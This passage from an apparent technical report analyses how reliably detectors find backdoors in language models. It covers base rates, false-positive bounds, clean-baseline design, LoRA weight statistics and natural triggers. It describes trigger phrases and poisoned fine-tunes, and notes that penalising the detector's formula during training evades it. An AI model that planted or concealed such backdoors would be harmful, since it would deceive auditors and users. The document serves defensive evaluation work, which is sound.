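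A larger scan wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a detector with PICCOLO's rates would flag 4.08% of models, compared with 4.00% if every model were clean. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. So they can't use a scan to measure a base rate far below the detector's false positive rate unless someone investigates each flagged model and can determine whether it is backdoored.

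Researchers have put some backdoored models into circulation. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of their test models from Hugging Face, and both have "backdoor" and the trigger word in their names. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the threat "has already happened in the wild". But its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model that gives false information was uploaded to a public hub to show that it would pass for the real one. This proves that the attack is feasible, but not how often criminals or governments attempt it.

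The base rate also depends on what counts as a backdoor. Some developers plant a secret trigger in their own model as a fingerprint, so that they can recognise copies later. This is a backdoor in the sense used here, but an auditor looking for sabotage may not care about it. Counting fingerprints raises the base rate. It may well also lower the detection rate, since Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind.

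Attacks through the files that accompany a model are much better documented. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a script that downloads password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository was among the top trending ones at the time and had more than 200,000 downloads. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a supposed language model, discovered in March 2026, that was a 10-kilobyte file with no real weights. The file gives an attacker remote control of the computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days. An earlier press report, heise online's *Hugging Face*, covers manipulated models that worked in a similar way.

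None of these cases should count toward the base rate for a backdoor detector, because the weights, if there are any, may be clean. The cases do show that attackers use model repositories and can reach many people there, which makes an attack through the weights more plausible. But an attacker who can get malicious code onto a victim's computer this easily has less reason to train a backdoor.

An auditor probably shouldn't read much into the lack of confirmed cases. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, although the example in their summary, a poisoned intrusion detector, is hypothetical. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, even in large models, and they note that a well-meaning developer could include poisoned data by accident. A backdoor in the weights is also hard to notice by design.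 The evidence is compatible with a base rate anywhere from practically zero to a few percent, and the positive predictive value of an alarm varies enormously over that range.

### Whose base rate?

For the operator of a public repository, the base rate is an ordinary frequency, the fraction of hosted models that are backdoored. Zeng and colleagues describe such a defender, the maintainer of a model-sharing platform. Suppose the operator scans 100,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, with a detector like PICCOLO. The detector would flag about 8 backdoored models and 4,000 clean ones. The operator wouldn't know that 10 models were backdoored, but could get some idea of the number by investigating the flagged models.

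The operator also has to decide whether to count models or downloads. If most backdoored models were uploads that nobody uses, the share of models with backdoors would overstate the danger to a typical user. It would understate the danger if a single backdoored model had 190,000 downloads a month.

For a company about to buy one model from one supplier, the share of backdoored models on Hugging Face has little bearing on whether that model has a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor in roughly this situation, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no reference model and "no certainty that the model is poisoned". The prior is a judgement about this one case, and depends on who had access to the training data and the weights, what an attacker would gain, and how well the supplier can document the model's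 origin.

Reasonable people will disagree about such a prior, but the odds form shows how much the disagreement matters. After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20, a buyer who started with a 1% probability of a backdoor should raise it to 17%, and one who started with 10% should raise it to 69%. Both results depend on the buyer's prior, so neither is a measured error rate of the detector.

A laboratory that audits its own model also has to judge a single case, but it knows more. It can inspect the training data, and it knows which employees could change the data or the weights. When there are no signs of tampering, this might justify a prior far below 1 in 1,000, and a backdoor would then remain improbable even after an alarm from any of the detectors in the table. If the laboratory has found an intruder in the training cluster or a batch of suspicious documents, a prior of 10% or 30%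 might be more sensible, and a backdoor would be much more probable after the same alarm. The laboratory should avoid counting evidence twice, though. If the suspicious documents led it to run the detector, they belong in the prior, and it shouldn't raise the odds for them again after the alarm.

### How many clean models does a test need?

The false positive rates treated as known so far come from small samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded no false alarms on 13 clean models, and Microsoft's account for general readers describes the scanner's false positive rate as low. If the true rate is *f* and the models are independent, the chance of no false alarms on *n* clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 13 models, this is 51% if the true rate is 5% and 25% if it is 10%, so the result doesn't rule out a detector that flags one clean model in ten.

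Statisticians usually report the rate at which the observed result would become improbable. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The bound is 21% for 13 models and 4.2% for 70, the number on which the TrojAI meta classifier raised no false alarms. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer once *n* is more than a few dozen.

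The bound can then replace the false positive rate in Bayes' rule. Microsoft's scanner had a detection rate of 88%, so its likelihood ratio could be as low as 0.88/0.21, or a little over 4. At a base rate of 1%, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The next table shows how the lower end would rise if the scanner were tested on more clean models with no false positives and its detection rate stayed at 88%.

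| Clean models without a false alarm | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Lowest predictive value, base rate 1% | Lowest predictive value, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 17% | 2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 47% | 8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

A test needs 299 clean models and no false alarms to bound the false positive rate below 1%, and 2,995 clean models with no false alarms to bound it below 0.1%. The largest group of clean models in the previous section's tests had 70.

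The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, so an auditor might prefer a single best guess. Laplace's rule of succession provides one by assuming that every possible false positive rate was equally likely before the test. After 13 clean models and no alarms, the estimated chance that the next clean model will be flagged is 1 in 15. If 1% of models have backdoors, an alarm from Microsoft's scanner would then mean a 12% probability of a backdoor. The starting assumption is arbitrary, but a single estimate is more useful for a decision than a range from 4% to 100%.

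An estimate based on a few false alarms is also imprecise. PICCOLO's 4% corresponds to 3 false alarms on 70 models. One-sided 95% bounds in each direction put the true rate between 1.2% and 10.7%, so the 17% calculated above for a base rate of 1% could be anywhere from 7% to about 40%. BAIT's single false alarm on 67 models is compatible with a rate as high as 6.9%, and at that rate its 40% in the first table would fall to about 13%.

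Rankings of detectors are just as uncertain. On the same 70 models, the meta classifier raised no false alarms and PICCOLO raised three. If the two detectors were equally prone to false alarms, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three came from PICCOLO. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the meta classifier has a lower false positive rate.

These calculations assume that the developers finalized the detector before they saw the clean models. Arp and colleagues warn against adjusting settings on the test data, which they call biased parameter selection. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a detector on the same 13 clean models, and each version has a true false positive rate of 20%. Any one version has a 5.5% chance of raising no alarms. But if the versions make their errors independently, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the ten raises none, and the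 team would be tempted to publish that version.

Only clean models can make the estimate of a false positive rate more precise, so adding backdoored models doesn't help. ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, has roughly 800 backdoored models, with a range of attack objectives, triggers, poisoning rates and model sizes. If they behaved as independent cases, a detection rate near 88% would be accurate to within two or three percentage points, but the false positive rate matters more than the detection rate when backdoors are rare.

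Money is one reason the clean groups are small. Each CodeScan model took 24 hours of processor time to train, so training 2,995 clean models at that rate would occupy one high-end graphics processor for more than eight years. Downloading existing models is much cheaper, but testers then have to trust strangers that the models are clean.

### Models from the same family

The formula for the upper bound assumes that each clean model is an independent draw, but test collections contain large groups of related models. Of the 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained or downloaded for the fixed-sentence test, 39 come from five base models. The team fine-tuned each base model with up to four methods and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds.

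Fine-tuning usually leaves most of what a model has learned in place. If a base model has memorised an odd phrase that sets off the detector, its fine-tuned copies probably have too, so the detector tends to flag all of them or none. Ten copies that pass therefore give little more evidence about the false positive rate than one copy that passes.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two members of a family, the sample is worth about

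*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent models. Take 70 clean models, ten from each of seven base models, and no false alarms. With no correlation the upper bound is 4.2%, as before. With a correlation of 0.3, the 70 models are worth about 19, and the bound rises to 15%. If copies of the same base model always get the same verdict, there are really only seven cases, and the bound is 35%.

A test without false alarms can't show which of these applies, because the correlation is visible only when some models set off the detector and others don't. The five backdoored models that the scanner missed in the Microsoft test offer a small hint. No two of them shared both a base model and a fine-tuning method, so different seeds did produce different verdicts. But the scanner detected all 15 models based on Microsoft's own Phi family and missed 5 of the 24 from the other three base models. If the misses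 were random, none would fall in the Phi family about 7% of the time, so the family may matter a little.

False alarms could easily cluster more than misses do. The scanner misses a backdoor when the leaked text doesn't yield the trigger or the trigger doesn't reach the final ten candidates, and both depend partly on chance in each training run. A false alarm on a clean model is more likely to come from the base model, which all the copies share.

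How useful the test is to an auditor depends on whether the suspect model belongs to a family in the test. If it is another fine-tune of a base model that was tested, results from many fine-tunes of that base model are useful evidence. If its base model is new, the number of families tested matters most, and testing 299 families would be very difficult.

### What a high AUC can hide

Even if a detector's AUC is near 1, most of the models it flags can be clean when backdoors are rare, because AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. An auditor who expects one backdoor in a thousand models needs a false positive rate of a fraction of a percent, and that part of the ROC curve contributes almost nothing to the AUC.

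When backdoors are rare, a detector with a lower AUC can be far better for an auditor, as two invented detectors show. The first scores every backdoored model above 99% of clean models but below the other 1%, so its AUC is 0.99. The second scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean one and ranks the other 20% no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.90. If 0.1% of models are backdoored, the first detector can't flag any of them without also flagging 1% of the clean models, so at best 9% of its alarms are right. The second can find 80% of the backdoored models without any false alarms.

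Arp and colleagues illustrate the point with a ROC curve for data with one attack per hundred harmless cases. Although the curve looks excellent, the precision is too low for many security uses. They recommend plotting precision against recall for rare events, but caution that this also misleads if the test data contain too many attacks. A collection in which half the models are backdoored has this problem, so evaluators have to recalculate precision for a realistic base rate before plotting it.

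Their other suggestion is a bounded AUC, which measures the area only up to the highest false positive rate the user could tolerate. This is a better summary, but it needs many clean models. With 70, a single false alarm raises the measured rate from 0 to 1.4%, so a curve cut off at 1% covers only thresholds that produce no false alarms. A 1% limit leaves room for one false alarm only if there are at least 100 clean models.

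BAIT's AUC of 1.00 on 12 models from TrojAI round 19 is an extreme case. If six of them were clean and an auditor set the threshold at the highest clean score, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 39%. The formula for the upper bound also applies here because (1 − *f*)ⁿ is the chance that none of *n* clean models falls among the highest-scoring share *f* of all clean models.

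## How should the clean models be chosen?

A detector's false positive rate depends on which clean models it examines, as well as on how many. In one experiment, a detector flagged none of the clean models in a group of four and all of those in a group of three, using the same threshold. The only deliberate difference between the groups was a training setting unrelated to backdoors.

Clean models show which detector scores are normal. Developers use some of them to build a detector or set its threshold, and testers use others to measure its false positive rate. Both sets should resemble the backdoored models in everything except the backdoor, because a detector can separate the groups by any other difference. If all the backdoored models in a collection had been trained for longer than the clean ones, a detector that measured only training length would separate the groups perfectly but wouldn't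 help an auditor find backdoors.

The clean models should also be as varied as the ones an auditor will encounter, though this is hard to achieve while keeping them closely matched to the backdoored models. Most published collections are closely matched but have little variety.

### How a training setting can look like a backdoor

The experiment with the three flagged models used LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that a user adds to a base model instead of retraining all of it. An adapter's rank, commonly 8, 16 or 32, limits how complex the changes can be. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. The poisoned adapters also learned to label a hijacking attempt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section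 3.2".

Lelle's weight analysis calculates the size of the adapter's change to each of the model's 196 adapted matrices, corrected for the matrix's dimensions. The score is the standard deviation of these sizes. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters of rank 16, the score had an AUC of 1.00. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and applied it to adapters of other ranks.

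| LoRA rank | Scores of clean adapters | Scores of poisoned adapters | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Within each rank, the score separates clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. But doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raises the score about five times as much as poisoning does. If a test had used clean adapters of rank 16 and poisoned ones of rank 32, the AUC would have been 1.00 even if the poison had left no trace in the weights. If 30% of the clean adapters in a repository had rank 32 and behaved like these three, the detector's false positive rate there would be about 30%, although the original test found no false positives.

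Even at rank 16, the separation is less secure than the AUC suggests. The gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one is 0.010, about a third of the range that the four clean adapters cover. (Lelle describes the gap as roughly an order of magnitude relative to that range, which the printed figures don't support.) If the threshold is set at the highest of the four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter of the same kind has a one in five chance of scoring above it, by the ranking argument used for UNMASK.

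Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank. This is sensible, but it only works for settings the file records, which normally don't include the supplier's learning rate or random seed.

### Candidates for a clean baseline

Testers can choose among several kinds of clean model, and a low false positive rate means something different for each.

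| Clean model | How it differs from a backdoored fine-tune | What a low false positive rate on it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | Has had no fine-tuning | The detector ignores the base model's own quirks |
| Fine-tune on the same data without the poison | Lacks the poisoned examples | The detector ignores the task and the training recipe used in the test |
| Fine-tunes with other data, settings and methods | Lacks the poison, and differs in task or recipe | The detector tolerates ordinary variation |
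| Models from public repositories | In ways that nobody has recorded | The detector tolerates the kind of model an auditor will meet, if these models are clean |
| Models with a harmless, disclosed reply to a set phrase | The conditional behaviour is neither secret nor harmful | The detector distinguishes a backdoor from other conditional behaviour |

The base model is a poor test for detectors that analyze how a model's weights differ from the base, because that difference is zero. It is more useful for detectors that examine a model's output. If such a detector raises the same alarm on the base model as on the suspect, the supplier's fine-tuning probably didn't cause it. This check requires one extra scan, and an auditor can run it for every alarm.

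Clean models fine-tuned on the same data as the backdoored ones, like most of those in the BAIT test, are a much closer match. But poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones in more than the behaviour they plant. In Lelle's data, they contain an unusual phrase and contradict the ordinary examples, because the same hijacking prompt appears once with the right label and once with the wrong one.

Some of Lelle's results suggest that this matters. The 1.5-billion-parameter adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor. The trigger succeeded on at most 1.7% of prompts, the same as for a clean adapter. But their weight scores were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean maximum of 1.052. Something other than a working backdoor must have raised the scores, perhaps the contradictory labels. A better control would be an adapter trained on the same extra prompts, with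 the RFC phrase in front and the correct label. If it scored as high as the poisoned adapters, the detector would be measuring the extra data.

Adapters from such failed attacks are also hard to label. They aren't clean, because somebody tried to plant a backdoor in them, but they don't contain a backdoor that works. An auditor may well want to know about the attempt. Testers should report these models as a separate group, since counting them as backdoored or clean would distort one of the two rates.

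Varying the random seed is the easiest way to make clean models differ, but it is not enough. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses different seeds for the test adapters than for the adapters used to build the detector, and sets the threshold on a separate validation split. This prevents the detector from being tested on near copies of its training examples. But the standard setup uses only rank 16 and one layer, so the main test covers variation within a single configuration. The study tests changes of rank and layer separately, and Lelle's threshold failed under such changes.

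Public repositories offer far more variety at little cost, but testers have to assume that the models are clean. If some are backdoored, correct detections count as false alarms. For example, if the true false positive rate is 1%, the detection rate is 80% and one model in a hundred is backdoored, the measured false positive rate would be 1.8%, almost twice the true one. This error is relatively safe because it makes the detector look worse than it is. Discarding flagged models as "probably backdoored" is more dangerous because it also removes every false alarm from the count.

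A model with a disclosed reply to a set phrase is the hardest case. A bank might train a customer-service model to answer "lost card" with the same emergency instructions every time. The mechanism could be identical to a fixed-output backdoor, and only the supplier's documentation and the harmlessness of the reply make the model clean. A detector that looks for phrases with a strong, uniform effect should flag it. Whether the auditor counts this as a false positive depends on the purpose of the audit, but a test without such models can't measure how often the detector flags them.

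### Worked case: finding a trigger in the weights

The preprint *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that tries to name part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method fails completely without a baseline. It needs the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of it, but no backdoored examples.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start makes the model agree with the user instead. The training data also contain decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model should still answer correctly. A method that only detects that a prefix is special could easily return a decoy.

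The method subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect model. It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. For each token, it takes the vector that normally represents the token at a given layer, computed in the base model after five neutral sentence openings, and multiplies it by the weight difference for each matrix that receives the layer's input. The token's salience is the average length of the resulting vectors. A token should have high salience if fine-tuning built something that responds to it.

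Salience is almost useless on its own. Khilar ranked all tokens by salience in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to change the same directions in a given base model whatever the data, so the same tokens rank highest each time. A token's high rank may therefore reflect the base model more than the suspect model.

Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history in clean models. The method forms every pair of clean fine-tunes, calculates the token's salience for the difference between the two, and records the mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The token's standardised score in the suspect is

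*z* = (salience − μ) / *s*.

Standardising salience against the clean models can change which token ranks first. Suppose the token "the" has a salience of 10 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its *z* is 0.5. The token "ledger" has a salience of only 4, but its clean mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its *z* is 6.

The method calculates *z* at several places in the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest value, and returns the top token made up of three or more letters and nothing else. In a direct comparison on three backdoors, it found a trigger token in all three with standardisation and in none without it. On triggers that Khilar devised after settling on the statistic, it found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two base models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium.

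Khilar recommends using at least five clean models in addition to the reference. The five models make ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so the standard deviation is less certain than it would be with ten independent values. To limit this problem, Khilar raises the smallest standard deviations to a minimum value, which keeps a token from getting a huge score merely because the clean models happened to agree about it.

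### Does a closer reference help?

Khilar also compared references for three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". For each model, the table gives the ranks of two trigger tokens and of the best-ranked token found only in a decoy.

| Reference | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best decoy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |
| Clean fine-tune without any prefixes | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
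| Twin from the same random seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |

The closer the reference model is to the suspect model, the more clearly the trigger stands out. Part of the improvement in the last row comes from standardisation, which Khilar applied only there. An auditor could rarely use such a twin, because training one requires the supplier's seed and most of the supplier's data.

The clean models don't have to be fine-tuned on the suspect's task, at least for naming the trigger. On six further backdoors, the method named the trigger correctly every time, whether the clean models had learned the same task or an unrelated one. With a reference that, judging by its description, had also seen prefixes in training, it named only four correctly and returned a decoy for the other two.

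Khilar ranked the token "protocol" in two models without the backdoor, using the base model as the reference. It came 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune but 107th in the "honest twin", which was apparently trained on the same prefixes, always with correct answers. So a phrase can leave a strong trace in a clean model's weights simply because it was common in the training data. Standardisation removes what all clean fine-tunes have in common, so it can't remove a trace that only the suspect's data would leave.

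### Two false alarms and their cure

Khilar also uses these scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, flagging it if its highest *z* exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest value from clean models that had no part in the baseline. At first this produced no false positives, but all the clean models had the same training recipe. When Khilar added clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of the six clean models in the test exceeded the threshold. Both had been trained at the lower rate, and they scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

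Gentler training probably looks more like a backdoor because the test subtracts the reference model from the suspect. The baseline consists of differences between two fine-tunes that had both moved a normal distance from the base model. A slowly trained suspect has hardly moved, so its difference from the reference is mostly the reference's own fine-tuning with the sign reversed. Khilar describes the extreme case, in which a layer hasn't changed at all and gives spuriously high scores.

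The fix is to rescale every model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. After this rescaling, none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspect models. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

This is good evidence that the learning rate caused the false alarms, but weak evidence about the false positive rate after the correction, because Khilar devised the correction in response to these alarms and there were only six clean models. With no alarms on six models, the true rate could still be as high as 39%. Rescaling also corrects only for the size of the weight changes. A clean model with an unusual pattern of changes could still score too high, for example because its training data repeat one phrase thousands of times.

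The thresholds for the other base models are even less reliable. The Qwen2.5-0.5B threshold was set from a single clean model, so the next clean model of the same kind has an even chance of exceeding it. The weakest Qwen backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which leaves little room to raise the threshold without missing that backdoor. Clean fine-tunes of Qwen also vary more than those of SmolLM2, the model on which Khilar developed the method. The size of the weight changes ranged from 0.60 to 1.27 times the median for Qwen, compared with 0.96 to 1.05 for SmolLM2.

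Considerable limits remain. Khilar worked alone, on one artificial task, and standardised scores exist only for models of up to half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the formula can add it to the training objective as a penalty. In Khilar's test, this prevented the method from identifying the trigger in either of two designs, at every penalty strength, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

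### Does a threshold survive a larger model?

Khilar warns that weight analysis may not work on larger models, and cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. These figures come from Lelle's adapter study and describe one weight statistic, the standard deviation explained above, on one task, so they aren't a general result about weight analysis.

Lelle repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The clean scores ran from 0.578 to 0.632 and the poisoned ones from 0.573 to 0.642. All of them are far below the old threshold of 1.052, so a detector using it would have missed every poisoned adapter. A new threshold wouldn't help much, because the two ranges are almost the same. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of only 0.70.

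The random seed explains most of the variation in scores at this size. It determines the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which prompts are poisoned. Scores differed by at most 0.027 among adapters with the same seed, across all amounts of poison, but by up to 0.064 among adapters with the same amount of poison and different seeds. Poisoning shifted the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the smaller model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one.

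The overlap deserves more weight than the exact figure of 0.65, which means that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of 76 pairs. All these pairs involve the same four clean adapters, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.93. The two models also differed in how heavily their adapters were poisoned. The smaller model's poisoned adapters had 15 to 24 poisoned examples each, whereas 12 of the larger model's 19 had 10 or fewer, and the backdoor barely worked in some of them. But the larger model's adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as its clean ones, so weaker poisoning can't fully explain the overlap.

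Lelle then tried a model from another family, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The original statistic failed there too, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others reached 1.00. Lelle takes this as a sign that weight analysis works on Llama with a different statistic. But the test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning had a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 19 statistics, one or two would be expected to do so by luck, and four isn't very surprising because many of them measure nearly the same thing.

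A second detector in the study transferred better. It puts each of 20 phrases in front of known hijacking attempts and records the share the adapter calls harmless. The score is the highest of these shares minus their average. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025 on the small Qwen model and kept it for the others. In the two new tests, every poisoned adapter scored at least 0.168, and the clean adapters scored 0.016 and 0.012. The threshold probably held because a share of prompts means the same thing in any model, while the size of a weight change has no natural scale.

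For false positives, however, the only evidence is one clean adapter from each new model, so the false positive rate on new models is almost untested. The study shows that the detection rate transferred, but under favourable conditions. The phrases included several RFC references close to the real trigger, which an auditor would have had to think of.

### Detectors that specialise in one collection

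IARPA's evaluators looked for the same weakness in the TrojAI programme by running detectors on rounds other than the ones they were built for. The three rounds they used consisted of image classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for language models. One team's detectors for round 3 did well on that round and badly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's early detectors were similarly narrow, but its later ones for round 4 also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as progress, and the improvement suggests that exposure to more varied models made the detectors less specialised.

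The evaluators also compared results on the models that teams could train on with those on sequestered models. In round 4, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the sequestered ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the sequestered ones. A false positive rate that developers measure on their own clean models could likewise be too low, because the detector may be overfitted to those models. The evaluators scored submissions by cross-entropy, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from false alarms and how much from missed backdoors.

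Other evidence from the programme does separate errors on clean models from errors on backdoored ones. The evaluators took a detector built from boosted decision trees and retrained it with 128 different values of one setting at a time. They ran each version on 59 clean and 60 backdoored object-detection models. By their counts, when they varied the detector's learning rate, it was wrong in 9.4% of verdicts on clean models and 11.1% of verdicts on backdoored ones. When they varied the number of trees, the figures were 8.7% and 3.4%. In this case, a bad learning rate mostly made the detector miss more backdoored models and hardly affected the false positive rate.

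These settings belong to the detector, not to the models it examines. They matter for clean baselines because many detectors need retraining for each new kind of model. Retraining produces a new detector, so the published false positive rate no longer applies.

In some rounds, the evaluators used adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disturbed inputs, to help train the test models. This had nothing to do with the backdoors, but its settings also appeared to have an unintended effect on how easily detectors found the poisoned models. The analysis left out the clean models, so it doesn't show whether the same settings also cause false alarms, but it does show that testers can't tell in advance which settings are harmless.

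### A specification for a clean set

No collection can cover every combination of settings. For one TrojAI round with 288 models, the evaluators estimated that there were about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they controlled. Testers therefore have to choose, and they can do so sensibly by training a few clean models with extreme settings first and seeing which settings change the detector's score. On the evidence above, a set whose false positive rate deserves some trust would meet these conditions:

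1. The testers state which models the rate is meant to apply to: which base models, which sizes, which tasks and which methods of fine-tuning. A rate measured on rank-16 adapters of one base model is a rate for those adapters.

2. Each backdoored model has a clean partner with the same base model, data and recipe. The partner's training data contain the trigger phrase as often as the backdoored model's do, but with ordinary answers.

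3. Learning rate, length of training, adapter rank, seed and fine-tuning method vary over the same range in both groups. As a check, the testers try to predict which models are backdoored from these settings alone. If they do better than chance, the detector could too.

4. The set includes fine-tunes on unrelated data, and some on data that are narrow or repetitive. It also includes models with a harmless reply to a set phrase, which the testers report separately.

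5. Public models come from developers who document their training. A flagged model stays in the count as a false positive unless evidence other than the detector's score shows that someone planted a backdoor in it.

6. The clean models that set the threshold and the ones that measure the false positive rate come from different base models and recipes, not just different seeds. Anyone who changes the detector after seeing the results needs new clean models for the next test.

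7. If people make the final judgement, they also receive unmodified models, without knowing which ones these are. The share of these that they call backdoored is the false positive rate of the whole audit, which may be higher or lower than the detector's.

8. The testers publish the score and training settings of every clean model, and a separate false positive rate for each kind, with the number of models behind it. An auditor can then use the rate for the kind that most resembles the suspect, and set a different threshold if necessary.

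## Why do clean models behave as if they had backdoors?

A detector can raise false alarms even on clean models that match the backdoored ones in every training setting. Ordinary training leaves a model with many unintended weaknesses. Some resemble backdoors because a particular word or string changes the model's behaviour on almost any input. These natural triggers mainly cause false alarms in trigger inversion, which searches for such words and strings. False alarms in weight analysis have other causes, such as the low learning rate in Khilar's test.

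### Why a longer search finds more triggers

Trigger inversion searches many candidate inputs and flags a model if the best one passes a fixed threshold, for example by forcing the same answer to 90% of test prompts. If a share *q* of candidates passes in a clean model, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with *N* when *q* is 1 in 100,000.

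| Search | Candidates | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, one target behaviour | 1,000 | 1% |
| A whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one target behaviour | 32,000 | 27% |
| The same vocabulary, ten target behaviours | 320,000 | 96% |

To bring the last row back down to 1%, the developers would have to raise the detector's threshold until only about one candidate in 32 million passed. That would also make the detector miss weaker backdoors.

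The table overstates the number of separate chances, because similar words have similar effects and so real candidates aren't independent. But most real searches use the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output, so they find rare successes much sooner than random sampling would. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10¹³ three-token strings. Even if only one in ten billion met the threshold, there would be more than 3,000 such strings.

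Early work on text classifiers shows that a larger search space can yield stronger triggers in clean models. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words that push a normally trained model towards a chosen answer whatever the rest of the input says. One of their models classified film reviews and recognised 86% of the positive ones. They excluded words that express a sentiment, because a word like "amazing" ought to influence the answer. Adding one word reduced the share of positive reviews recognised to 46%, adding three reduced it to 29%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%.

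Suppose a detector flags this classifier if some trigger makes it call at least 80% of positive reviews negative. The same classifier would pass if the detector searched triggers of one or three words, and fail if it searched triggers of ten. Limiting the search to short triggers would avoid this false positive, but it would also make the detector less likely to find a planted trigger.

### Shortcuts in the training data

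Many natural triggers come from patterns in the data that help a model get the right answer in training but have little to do with the task. Wallace and colleagues found examples in models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they added "nobody" to the start of the second sentence, one model classified 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

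The word "championship" worked nearly as well as "nobody", though it lacks the negative meaning that could explain the mistake. It reduced accuracy on the same class of examples from about 90% to below 1% in all three models tested, including one that the researchers hadn't used in the search. Wallace and colleagues link such words to known biases in the dataset. A model can score well by relying on a word that appears mostly in one class of training examples, and other models trained on the same data are likely to learn the same shortcut.

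The shortcuts work better in some directions than in others. For sentence pairs that were contradictions, the best triggers reduced accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. A detector that looked only for triggers that change "contradiction" to another answer might pass these models. But an auditor doesn't know which answer an attacker would have chosen, so the detector has to test every direction, and one easy direction is enough to cause a false alarm.

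In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined how common such weaknesses are. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text models, and searched them for counterparts to 20 published kinds of backdoor attack. They counted a weakness as a "natural backdoor" if one fixed change to the input made the model misclassify most inputs without changing what a person would see in them. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

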